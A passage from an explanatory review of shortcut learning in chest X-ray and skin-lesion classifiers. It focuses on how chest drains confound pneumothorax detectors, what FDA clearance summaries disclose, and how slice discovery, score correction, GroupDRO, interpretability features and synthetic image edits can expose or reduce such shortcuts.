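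Annalise could probably fill in the four-cell table from labels it already has. Hillis and colleagues report that three radiologists labelled each of the more than 750,000 training X-rays, and that the list of findings included both drains and pneumothorax. Publishing the four counts would not reveal any patient's X-ray.

### What US clearance summaries disclose

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary for many of the products it clears. Innolitics reprints the summary for a product from the Korean company Lunit, along with the FDA's rule for software that prioritises X-rays. The rule requires test data with enough cases from "important cohorts", including groups defined by clinically relevant confounders, which are features that could distort the results. Chest drains seem to qualify as confounders. This requirement covers the test data, so a maker could meet it without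 counting drains in its training images.

The table shows how five summaries describe the data for pneumothorax products.

| Product | Cleared | Training or development data | Pneumothorax test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage | 2021 | Size not given | 954 X-rays from the NIH collection and India |
| Annalise Enterprise CXR Triage Pneumothorax | 2022 | Over 1.5 million images from three continents | 949 cases from four US hospital sites |
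| GE HealthCare Critical Care Suite | 2023 | Over 12,000 images from six sources | 804 images from two North American sites |
| Qure.ai qXR-PTX-PE | 2023 | Shares by country, 74% from India | 613 scans from the US |
| Milvue SmartChest | 2024 | 9,560 images from four French institutions | 300 X-rays from the US |

According to Annalise's product summary, also hosted by Innolitics, at least three radiologists labelled each training case for signs of pneumothorax. The other four summaries do not give the number of training or test images with a chest drain.

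The FDA summary for Qure.ai's product comes closest. It lists "presence of hardware", a term that could cover drains, pacemakers or surgical wires, among the confounders in the test set. It gives no number for them and breaks down the pneumothorax results by sex and age, not by hardware.

Milvue gives the most detail about its training images. According to the FDA summary, 713 showed a pneumothorax, 1,435 showed fluid around the lung and 7,412 had no findings. If between a quarter and a half of the pneumothorax images had no drain, roughly as in the public collections, Milvue had about 180 to 360 such images, but this can't be checked from the summary. Drains and pneumothorax are correlated in real life, so the training images would include that correlation if they represent real life, as they do according to the summary because they came from an unfiltered stream of examinations.

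Two of the products have a link to public data. Innolitics' *Critical Care Suite with Pneumothorax Detection AI Algorithm* lists the National Institutes of Health (NIH) as one of GE's six sources. If GE trained on ChestX-ray14, the NIH's public collection, its data may have included some of the pneumothorax images that researchers have since labelled as having no chest drain. The summary does not specify which images GE used, so the number is unknown. Lunit used the NIH collection for testing. In every hand count, at least two fifths of the collection's pneumothorax images show a drain, so Lunit's AUC of 0.963 may come partly from patients whom doctors had already treated.

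### Tests of several products on the same images

Independent comparisons avoid some of these problems, because the testers choose the images and no maker controls the results. They have found large differences between products. *U.K. group evaluates CE-marked AI tools for pneumothorax accuracy* (Carey, 2025) reports that Katrina Nash of Oxford University Hospitals and colleagues tested nine products on 394 chest X-rays. Sensitivity ranged from 54.3% to 92.5%, and the lowest specificity was about 80%. RSNA describes another comparison, in which sensitivity for pneumothorax ranged from 63% to 90%. The tools raised more false alarms than radiologists did, and they performed worse when an X-ray showed several findings at once.

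Products vary in how well they detect lung cancer as well as pneumothorax. *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software* (Hall, 2026) reports lung cancer sensitivities from 20.8% to 77.8% for products from seven makers. An even result for one company's product is therefore weak evidence that another's will be even.

Neither account of the pneumothorax comparisons separates patients with drains from those without. A drain could be one of the "several findings" that made the tools in RSNA's account perform worse, but so could fluid or an infection. The American College of Radiology includes present and former drains (chest tubes) among the case attributes in its description of what a pneumothorax detector should handle.

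Even a small comparison could detect an effect as large as the one at Mass General Brigham. If half of the 394 X-rays in the British test showed no pneumothorax, and 8.5% of those had a drain, about 17 X-rays would have a drain but no pneumothorax. A product like Annalise's would raise false alarms on about nine of them, compared with about one if its specificity were the same with drains as without. Labelling drains in all 394 images at ten seconds each would take a little over an hour, and the same labels would work for all nine products.

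## Experiments on exposing a shortcut with the conflicting images

Many of the shortcuts in the earlier cases were found because someone already suspected a cue, such as a drain or a scale bar, and tested for it. Slice discovery is meant for developers who don't have a particular cue in mind. A program sorts images into groups, called slices, and picks out the slices on which a classifier does badly. A person then looks for what the images in each of those slices share. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used an early version of this method when their k-means clusters separated drained from undrained pneumothoraces.

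### How slice discovery works

Most methods have four steps:

1. A neural network converts each image into a vector, a list of numbers, so that images with similar content get similar vectors. This network can be the classifier itself or a separate model such as CLIP.
2. A program groups the images by their vectors, and usually also by the classifier's errors.
3. The program ranks the groups by how badly the classifier does on them.
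4. A person looks at the worst groups and names what their images have in common.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, combined content and error in one formula. Each group has a typical vector, a spread around it, and its own mix of true and predicted labels. For an image with vector z, true label y and predicted label ŷ, the probability of belonging to group j is proportional to

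P(j) × P(z | j) × [P(y | j) × P(ŷ | j)]^γ

P(j) is the group's share of all images, and the other terms measure how typical the image's content, label and prediction are for that group. The developer chooses γ. The program groups images by content alone when γ = 0, while a high γ makes it put misses, false alarms and correct answers in separate groups even when the images look alike.

The team tested Domino on 1,235 problems with known answers, made from photographs, chest X-rays and brain-wave recordings. In some, the classifier did badly on a rare kind of input. In others, a cue was correlated with the label, or many inputs of one kind were mislabeled. Domino identified the right group in 36% of the problems, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

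For photographs with a correlated cue, however, it was much simpler and more effective to sort the images by true and predicted label, ignoring their content. This makes sense because when a classifier follows a cue, most of its misses are positives without the cue and most of its false alarms are negatives with it. The errors are therefore already sorted by cue, and an ordinary error audit may be enough to expose the shortcut.

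### Chest drains, monitor cables and a gap between the sexes

Olesen and colleagues applied slice discovery to pneumothorax classifiers trained on ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert. They used one image per patient and equal numbers of men and women, and repeated the experiment with ten random splits of the data. A program used vectors from the classifier, but no drain labels, to group positive and negative images separately. It then ranked the groups by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth (1 for pneumothorax, 0 for none). Unlike AUC, the Brier score can be computed for a group in which every image has the same label.

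The team then used existing drain labels to compare the best and worst groups, and found that the share of images with drains differed. According to one sentence in the paper, the worst group of positives had more drains than average and the worst group of negatives had fewer, the reverse of what a drain shortcut would cause. This is probably a slip, because the team concluded that the classifiers used drains, and the classifiers' scores were higher for images with drains whatever the diagnosis. The team already knew about drains, so the experiment does not show that a newcomer would have spotted them.

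Their second experiment, on atelectasis, in which part of a lung deflates, is a better test of that. The team looked through the best and worst groups and noticed that heart monitor (ECG) cables seemed more common in some than in others. They labelled 100 random images from each group.

| Share of images with ECG cables | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Without atelectasis | 10% | 95% |
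| With atelectasis | 99% | 50% |

This pattern fits the shortcut "cables mean atelectasis", which nobody had reported before. Finding it took 400 labels, compared with the 3,709 images that two students checked for drains. But cables cannot be the whole explanation, because half of the worst group with atelectasis had them. Patients on a heart monitor also tend to be sicker, and the team did not add or remove cables to separate their effect from that of other signs of illness.

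Earlier studies had found that X-ray classifiers detected some diseases better in one sex than the other, even after training on equal numbers of men and women. Drains also helped explain this difference for pneumothorax. On CheXpert, Olesen and colleagues found a significant difference in AUC between the sexes (p < 0.001), but it was no longer significant when they tested on images in which drains were equally common in both (p > 0.1).

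The drain counts suggest how this could happen. Among CheXpert patients without a pneumothorax, drains were more common in men than in women, so a drain shortcut would get more of the men's negative images wrong, which should lower their AUC. In ChestX-ray14, drains were more common in men with a pneumothorax than in women with one, which should raise the men's AUC. A developer who only compared the sexes could have found a gap without learning that drains contributed to it. The lack of a significant difference does not prove that the gap disappeared, and the paper notes that differences in other illnesses could also contribute.

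### Weak groups without a named cue

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, adapted Domino to run without true labels, so that a hospital could use it on new patients. To test it, they added a fake hospital tag to 60%, 70% or 80% of the CheXpert images with an enlarged heart and to 40%, 30% or 20% of the others. They also added bright vertical lines in the same proportions, independently of the tag. They treated the lines as a known artifact and the tag as a hidden one.

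The classifier relied on the tag, and did so more heavily as the correlation grew, although even at the highest setting about a fifth of the training images conflicted with the correlation. Comparing images with and without lines missed most of the problem. The program's groups had about the same accuracies as the true groups with and without the tag. This is good evidence that slice discovery can find a cue without labels for it, at least when tens of thousands of training images conflict with the correlation and the cue always looks the same.

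The results on unaltered images are harder to interpret. For X-rays, the program repeatedly found groups on which accuracy was below 60%, compared with around 90% for most groups. For skin lesions, it found a group of 738 images, 17 of them malignant, on which the classifier was right only 5% of the time. Sorting patients by recorded details such as age and sex did not reveal groups with such low accuracy. The study does not identify a cue behind any of the groups the program found, and there may not be one.

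In the skin group, an accuracy of 5% means about 37 correct answers, so at least 684 of the roughly 701 errors were false alarms. Malignant lesions are rare in this collection, and the program heavily weighted the classifier's predictions when it formed the groups. A group mostly of images that the classifier had called malignant would have an accuracy this low even if the images had nothing else in common. Similarly, the weak X-ray groups may consist of borderline cases on which the classifier was unsure.

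Wrong labels cause a similar problem. If a program grouped X-rays that were labelled as pneumonia but show none, the classifier would seem to fail on that group even if it classified every image correctly. Rafferty and Rajan's radiologists rejected more than half of the pneumonia labels they checked, so such groups could be large. When a classifier seems to fail on a group, someone has to check the labels before looking for a shortcut.

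### Naming what the images share

The last step depends on a person. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people do it, using a model that detects objects in everyday photographs. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 images and described the kind of image they thought the model did badly on, such as broccoli on pizza. The researchers then collected more images that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on the object in general.

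The researchers could check 136 of the 180 descriptions. Students were right 35% of the time when they saw random errors, 49% when they saw groups from a method called PlaneSpot, and 73% when they saw groups from Domino. Only Domino's improvement over random errors was statistically significant.

A description that fitted the group well was no more likely to be correct. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the PlaneSpot and Domino groups. This is probably because the programs select images the model got wrong, so they could show twenty missed trains in snow even if the model recognises most trains in snow. After naming a possible cue, a developer therefore needs to test the model on the whole subgroup, including the images it got right. It also helps to ask several people, because the three students who saw each group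 all agreed in only 25% of cases.

Medical images may be harder, since the reviewer has to know what belongs in them. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, by Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026), a clinician supplied that knowledge. The clinician asked a coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs code, to train a pneumothorax classifier that did not depend on drains, using ChestX-ray14, which has no drain labels of its own. The agent proposed training a drain detector on the students' labels, and the clinician agreed. The agent then used the detector's output to balance the four combinations of drain and pneumothorax in training, and took other measures against the shortcut.

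| | Without the clinician's advice | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between drains and the classifier's output, adjusted for other factors | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Share of misses that had no drain | 84% | 32% |
| Share of false alarms that had a drain | 40% | 19% |
| AUC without drains, images from Nagoya, Japan | 0.701 | 0.898 |

If drains had played no role, about 16% of the false alarms would have included a drain, so 19% is close to ideal. The agent combined several measures, so the improvement may not all come from the conflicting images. Still, ChestX-ray14 had contained these images since its release, and developers could use them once someone had identified the cue and a program had labelled it. Zhao and colleagues warn that even experienced clinicians can find other shortcuts hard to recognise.

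### How many errors a reviewer has to read

Suppose a classifier misses 60% of the positives that conflict with a shortcut and 10% of the other positives. If 5% of the positives conflict, then out of 10,000 positives it misses 300 conflicting ones and 950 others. Conflicting images make up 24% of the misses, so a reviewer checking the misses in random order would need to look at about 42 to find ten conflicting ones.

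Wrong labels increase the number of misses the reviewer has to read to find ten conflicting images. Suppose 10% of the images labelled positive are really negative, and the classifier correctly rejects 90% of those. Each of these rejections counts as a miss because the label is wrong. The table shows how many misses the reviewer then has to read on average.

| Share of true positives that conflict | All labels correct | 10% of positive labels wrong |
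|---|---|---|
| 35% | 13 | 18 |
| 5% | 42 | 75 |
| 1% | 175 | 342 |

The first row is close to the official test set of ChestX-ray14, in which Pedersen and colleagues found no drain in 37% of the positives. Anyone who read twenty misses would probably have seen about ten pneumothoraces without a drain, but might not have noticed the pattern, because it is the absence of something. The false alarms would be easier to interpret, since many would show a drain.

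Reviewing even 342 X-rays takes less than three hours at 30 seconds each. Spotting the pattern is harder in the last row, because only 3% of the misses conflict and a reviewer would have little reason to think that those ten images belonged together. Finding ten such misses also requires about 1,700 X-rays that show the disease, even when every label is right. If one X-ray in ten shows the disease, that means 17,000 X-rays that the classifier did not train on.

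Slice discovery could help most in such cases. In Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests on X-rays with simulated errors, an average of seven or eight of the top ten images in the best-matching group belonged to the slice that the classifier did badly on. But a reviewer does not know in advance which group that is. The 2025 study by Bissoto and colleagues used 15 groups, so checking ten images from each would mean looking at 150 images. That is more than the reviewer would need to look at in the first two rows of the table and fewer than in the third.

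These experiments require held-out images, because a network may have memorised the conflicting images it trained on, as Sagawa and colleagues' bird network did. Holding out a fifth of that network's training set would have left only about 11 of the 56 waterbirds on land for testing, and at 60% accuracy the network would have misclassified four or five of them. Training five times, with a different fifth held out each time, would have yielded about 22 errors but required five times as much computation.

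### A quarter of the images conflict

Zech and colleagues varied the number of conflicting images in their engineered hospital cohorts. Researchers have since done the same with drains. Kina and Petersen chose CheXpert images so that 75% of the positives and 25% of the negatives had a drain. About 577 of the 2,307 training images therefore conflicted with the rule that images with a drain are positive and images without one are negative.

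These did not prevent the shortcut. The network's AUC was 0.995 on aligned test images and 0.226 on conflicting ones. The second figure is uncertain by about 0.13 either way because there were only 25 positives and 25 negatives, but it is clearly below 0.5.

A network could score like this by using the training data correctly. In this dataset, three quarters of positives and one quarter of negatives have drains. If the appearance of the lungs alone gave an AUC of 0.73, with bell-shaped scores, a network that combined it with the presence or absence of a drain optimally for these proportions would have an AUC of about 0.99 on aligned images and 0.12 on conflicting ones. More images in the same proportions would therefore not remove the shortcut, as in the pneumonia study.

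The overall AUC would not reveal the problem either. If the network's AUC among images with the same drain status were 0.73, its AUC on held-out images with the training proportions would still be about 0.85. A developer who knew about drains could easily have found the shortcut, since about 144 of the 577 validation images were conflicting images.

Kina and Petersen corrected the scores without retraining the network. They adjusted the scores separately for images with and without drains, to the values expected if pneumothorax were equally common in both groups. For example, if 75% of patients with a drain and 25% of those without have a pneumothorax, a score of 0.75 with a drain and a score of 0.25 without one both become 0.5. Each original score equals the rate of pneumothorax in its group, so the lungs added no evidence either way.

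After this correction, the AUC was 0.73 on both aligned and conflicting images. The network had evidently learned something about lungs, but the drains had influenced its predictions more. Retraining only the last layer on a small balanced set, a common alternative, scored 0.56 on a combined measure of the two AUCs, compared with 0.73 for the correction.

The correction requires drain labels for the validation images and for every new patient. Kina and Petersen got their labels from a detector trained on hand-labelled images, which had an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images. They kept only the images on which the detector was most confident, but a hospital could not exclude patients whose images gave low-confidence results.

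### Skin images with reversed artifacts

In *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022) studied how conflicting images can help when there are many artifacts. They again used trap sets, this time with adjustable strength. At the strongest setting, the correlation between rulers and melanoma was 0.35 in training and −0.34 in testing.

They then compared several ways of training and testing a network at this setting.

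| Method | AUC on the trap test |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.58 |
| Suppressing the most influential features during training | 0.59 |
| GroupDRO, using artifact labels | 0.68 |
| GroupDRO, with the background also removed from test images | 0.74 |

GroupDRO concentrates training on whichever group of images currently has the highest loss. The team formed more than 90 groups, one for each combination of artifacts and diagnosis that occurred in the data, using artifact labels from seven detectors trained on hand-labelled images. Because some groups were very small, the team also used strong regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit individual images. The second method, which needs no artifact labels, hardly helped.

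For the last method, the team replaced everything around the lesion in the test images with random noise and enlarged the lesion to fill the picture. This alone raised the ordinary network's AUC from 0.58 to over 0.72. That network, too, had therefore learned to recognise melanoma to some extent, but the artifacts had hidden this ability.

The benefits did not carry over reliably to other collections. GroupDRO helped most when the new images had artifacts similar to those in training, such as dark corners. The networks seem to have learned to ignore particular artifacts rather than to rely on the lesion in general. When the artifacts were only weakly correlated with the diagnosis, GroupDRO did worse than ordinary training on the team's own test images, perhaps because the ordinary network could still use the artifacts to help predict the diagnosis.

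### No images conflict

Slice discovery, like an error audit, cannot expose a shortcut when the held-out images lack conflicting examples, as with the COVID-19 sources and the coloured patches. Another approach is to look inside the network for suspicious cues.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire tested this on chest X-rays in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026). They trained a simple classifier on the output of a fixed medical image network, RAD-DINO, using 576 CheXpert images with both a pneumothorax and a drain and 576 with neither. The test set had 25 images of each of the four combinations of these features. Accuracy on the worst combination was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% after training on balanced data.

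The team then looked for the cue without specifying what it was. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down another network's internal vectors into many features, each active on only a few parts of the images. From 12,288 features, they kept the 120 that best distinguished images with pneumothorax from those without. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, described what each feature highlighted and rated from 0 to 10 how likely it was to be a misleading cue rather than evidence of pneumothorax. It gave 38 of them a score of at least 8. Some of these highlighted drains, and others ECG leads, printed text or the edges of the image.

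The team then trained the classifier with a penalty for changing its answer in response to these features. Several versions matched or exceeded the 56.0% from balanced training. But with 25 test images per combination, that figure is uncertain by about 19 percentage points either way, and it is barely better than guessing. The experiment is stronger evidence that a language model can identify a drain as a possible shortcut than that the corrected classifier could recognise a pneumothorax.

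The method also needed information from outside the 1,152 training images. It relied on a language model that could already identify a drain as a treatment rather than a sign of the disease. To work out how the suspicious features affected the network's vectors, the team used 600 further images, 150 of each combination, half of them conflicting. They also chose the settings using 100 validation images with drain labels. The language model was not given the drain labels, but the team needed them to assemble both sets.

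A test with bird pictures needed less outside information. All 2,066 training pictures showed waterbirds on water or landbirds on land, and a network trained on them normally was right 51.6% of the time on the combination of bird and background it classified worst. Fel and colleagues then used 128 more pictures, showing each of 64 birds on both backgrounds, to find how the background changed the network's internal vectors. They did not need to know which birds were waterbirds. Penalising the network for using this difference raised that accuracy to between 93% and 97.7%.

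The team had to recalculate the difference during training. When they kept it fixed, the network learned to represent the background in a different way that the penalty did not cover. A developer who checks only the original representation could therefore wrongly conclude that the network no longer uses the background.

### Editing X-rays to create the missing combinations

Developers who lack conflicting images can also try to make them. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) did this in *RoentMod* for shortcuts in which a classifier uses one disease as a cue for another. Sick patients often have several findings at once, so a classifier may raise its score for pneumonia when it detects an enlarged heart. RoentMod is an image generator that adds a requested finding to a real X-ray and is meant to leave the rest unchanged. The original and edited X-rays then show the same patient without and with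 the finding.

A radiologist and a radiology resident judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. Six of the eight findings tested appeared in 89% to 99% of the images meant to show them. The team dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, because they appeared less reliably.

The researchers then ran four existing X-ray models on the original and edited images. They measured how many percentile points each edit moved a model's score, relative to that model's scores for the whole collection. For Ark+, adding a lung mass raised the scores for all the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points.

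Some of these increases may have been correct, because the generator also made changes that nobody had requested. It enlarged the heart in 35% to 50% of the images for most other findings, and in 92% of those for pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs). It also often added edema. Two of the models tended to predict edema whatever finding the researchers had added. This could be a shortcut, a response to real changes in the image, or a reaction to traces of the editing. Running images through the generator without adding a finding would help distinguish these explanations.

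The team also trained a new classifier on 65,315 real images from ChestX-ray14 and 136,000 synthetic ones. The generator often added other findings to the synthetic images, so the team based the training labels for those findings on how often the two readers had seen them. The classifier's AUC was 3% to 19% higher than that of an existing model trained only on real images from the same collection. On outside collections, it was 1% to 11% higher for five of the six findings. The existing model came from a different project, so other differences in training may account for part of the gain.

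Adding one finding at a time also created a new correlation, because a synthetic image with one disease was less likely to have another. The new classifier learned this correlation and gave scores that were too low when a patient had two diseases. Cooke and colleagues suggest adding several findings to the same image to avoid this. They did not edit drains, so nobody has yet used RoentMod to make the images that pneumothorax classifiers would need, with a drain added to a healthy chest or erased from one with a collapsed lung.
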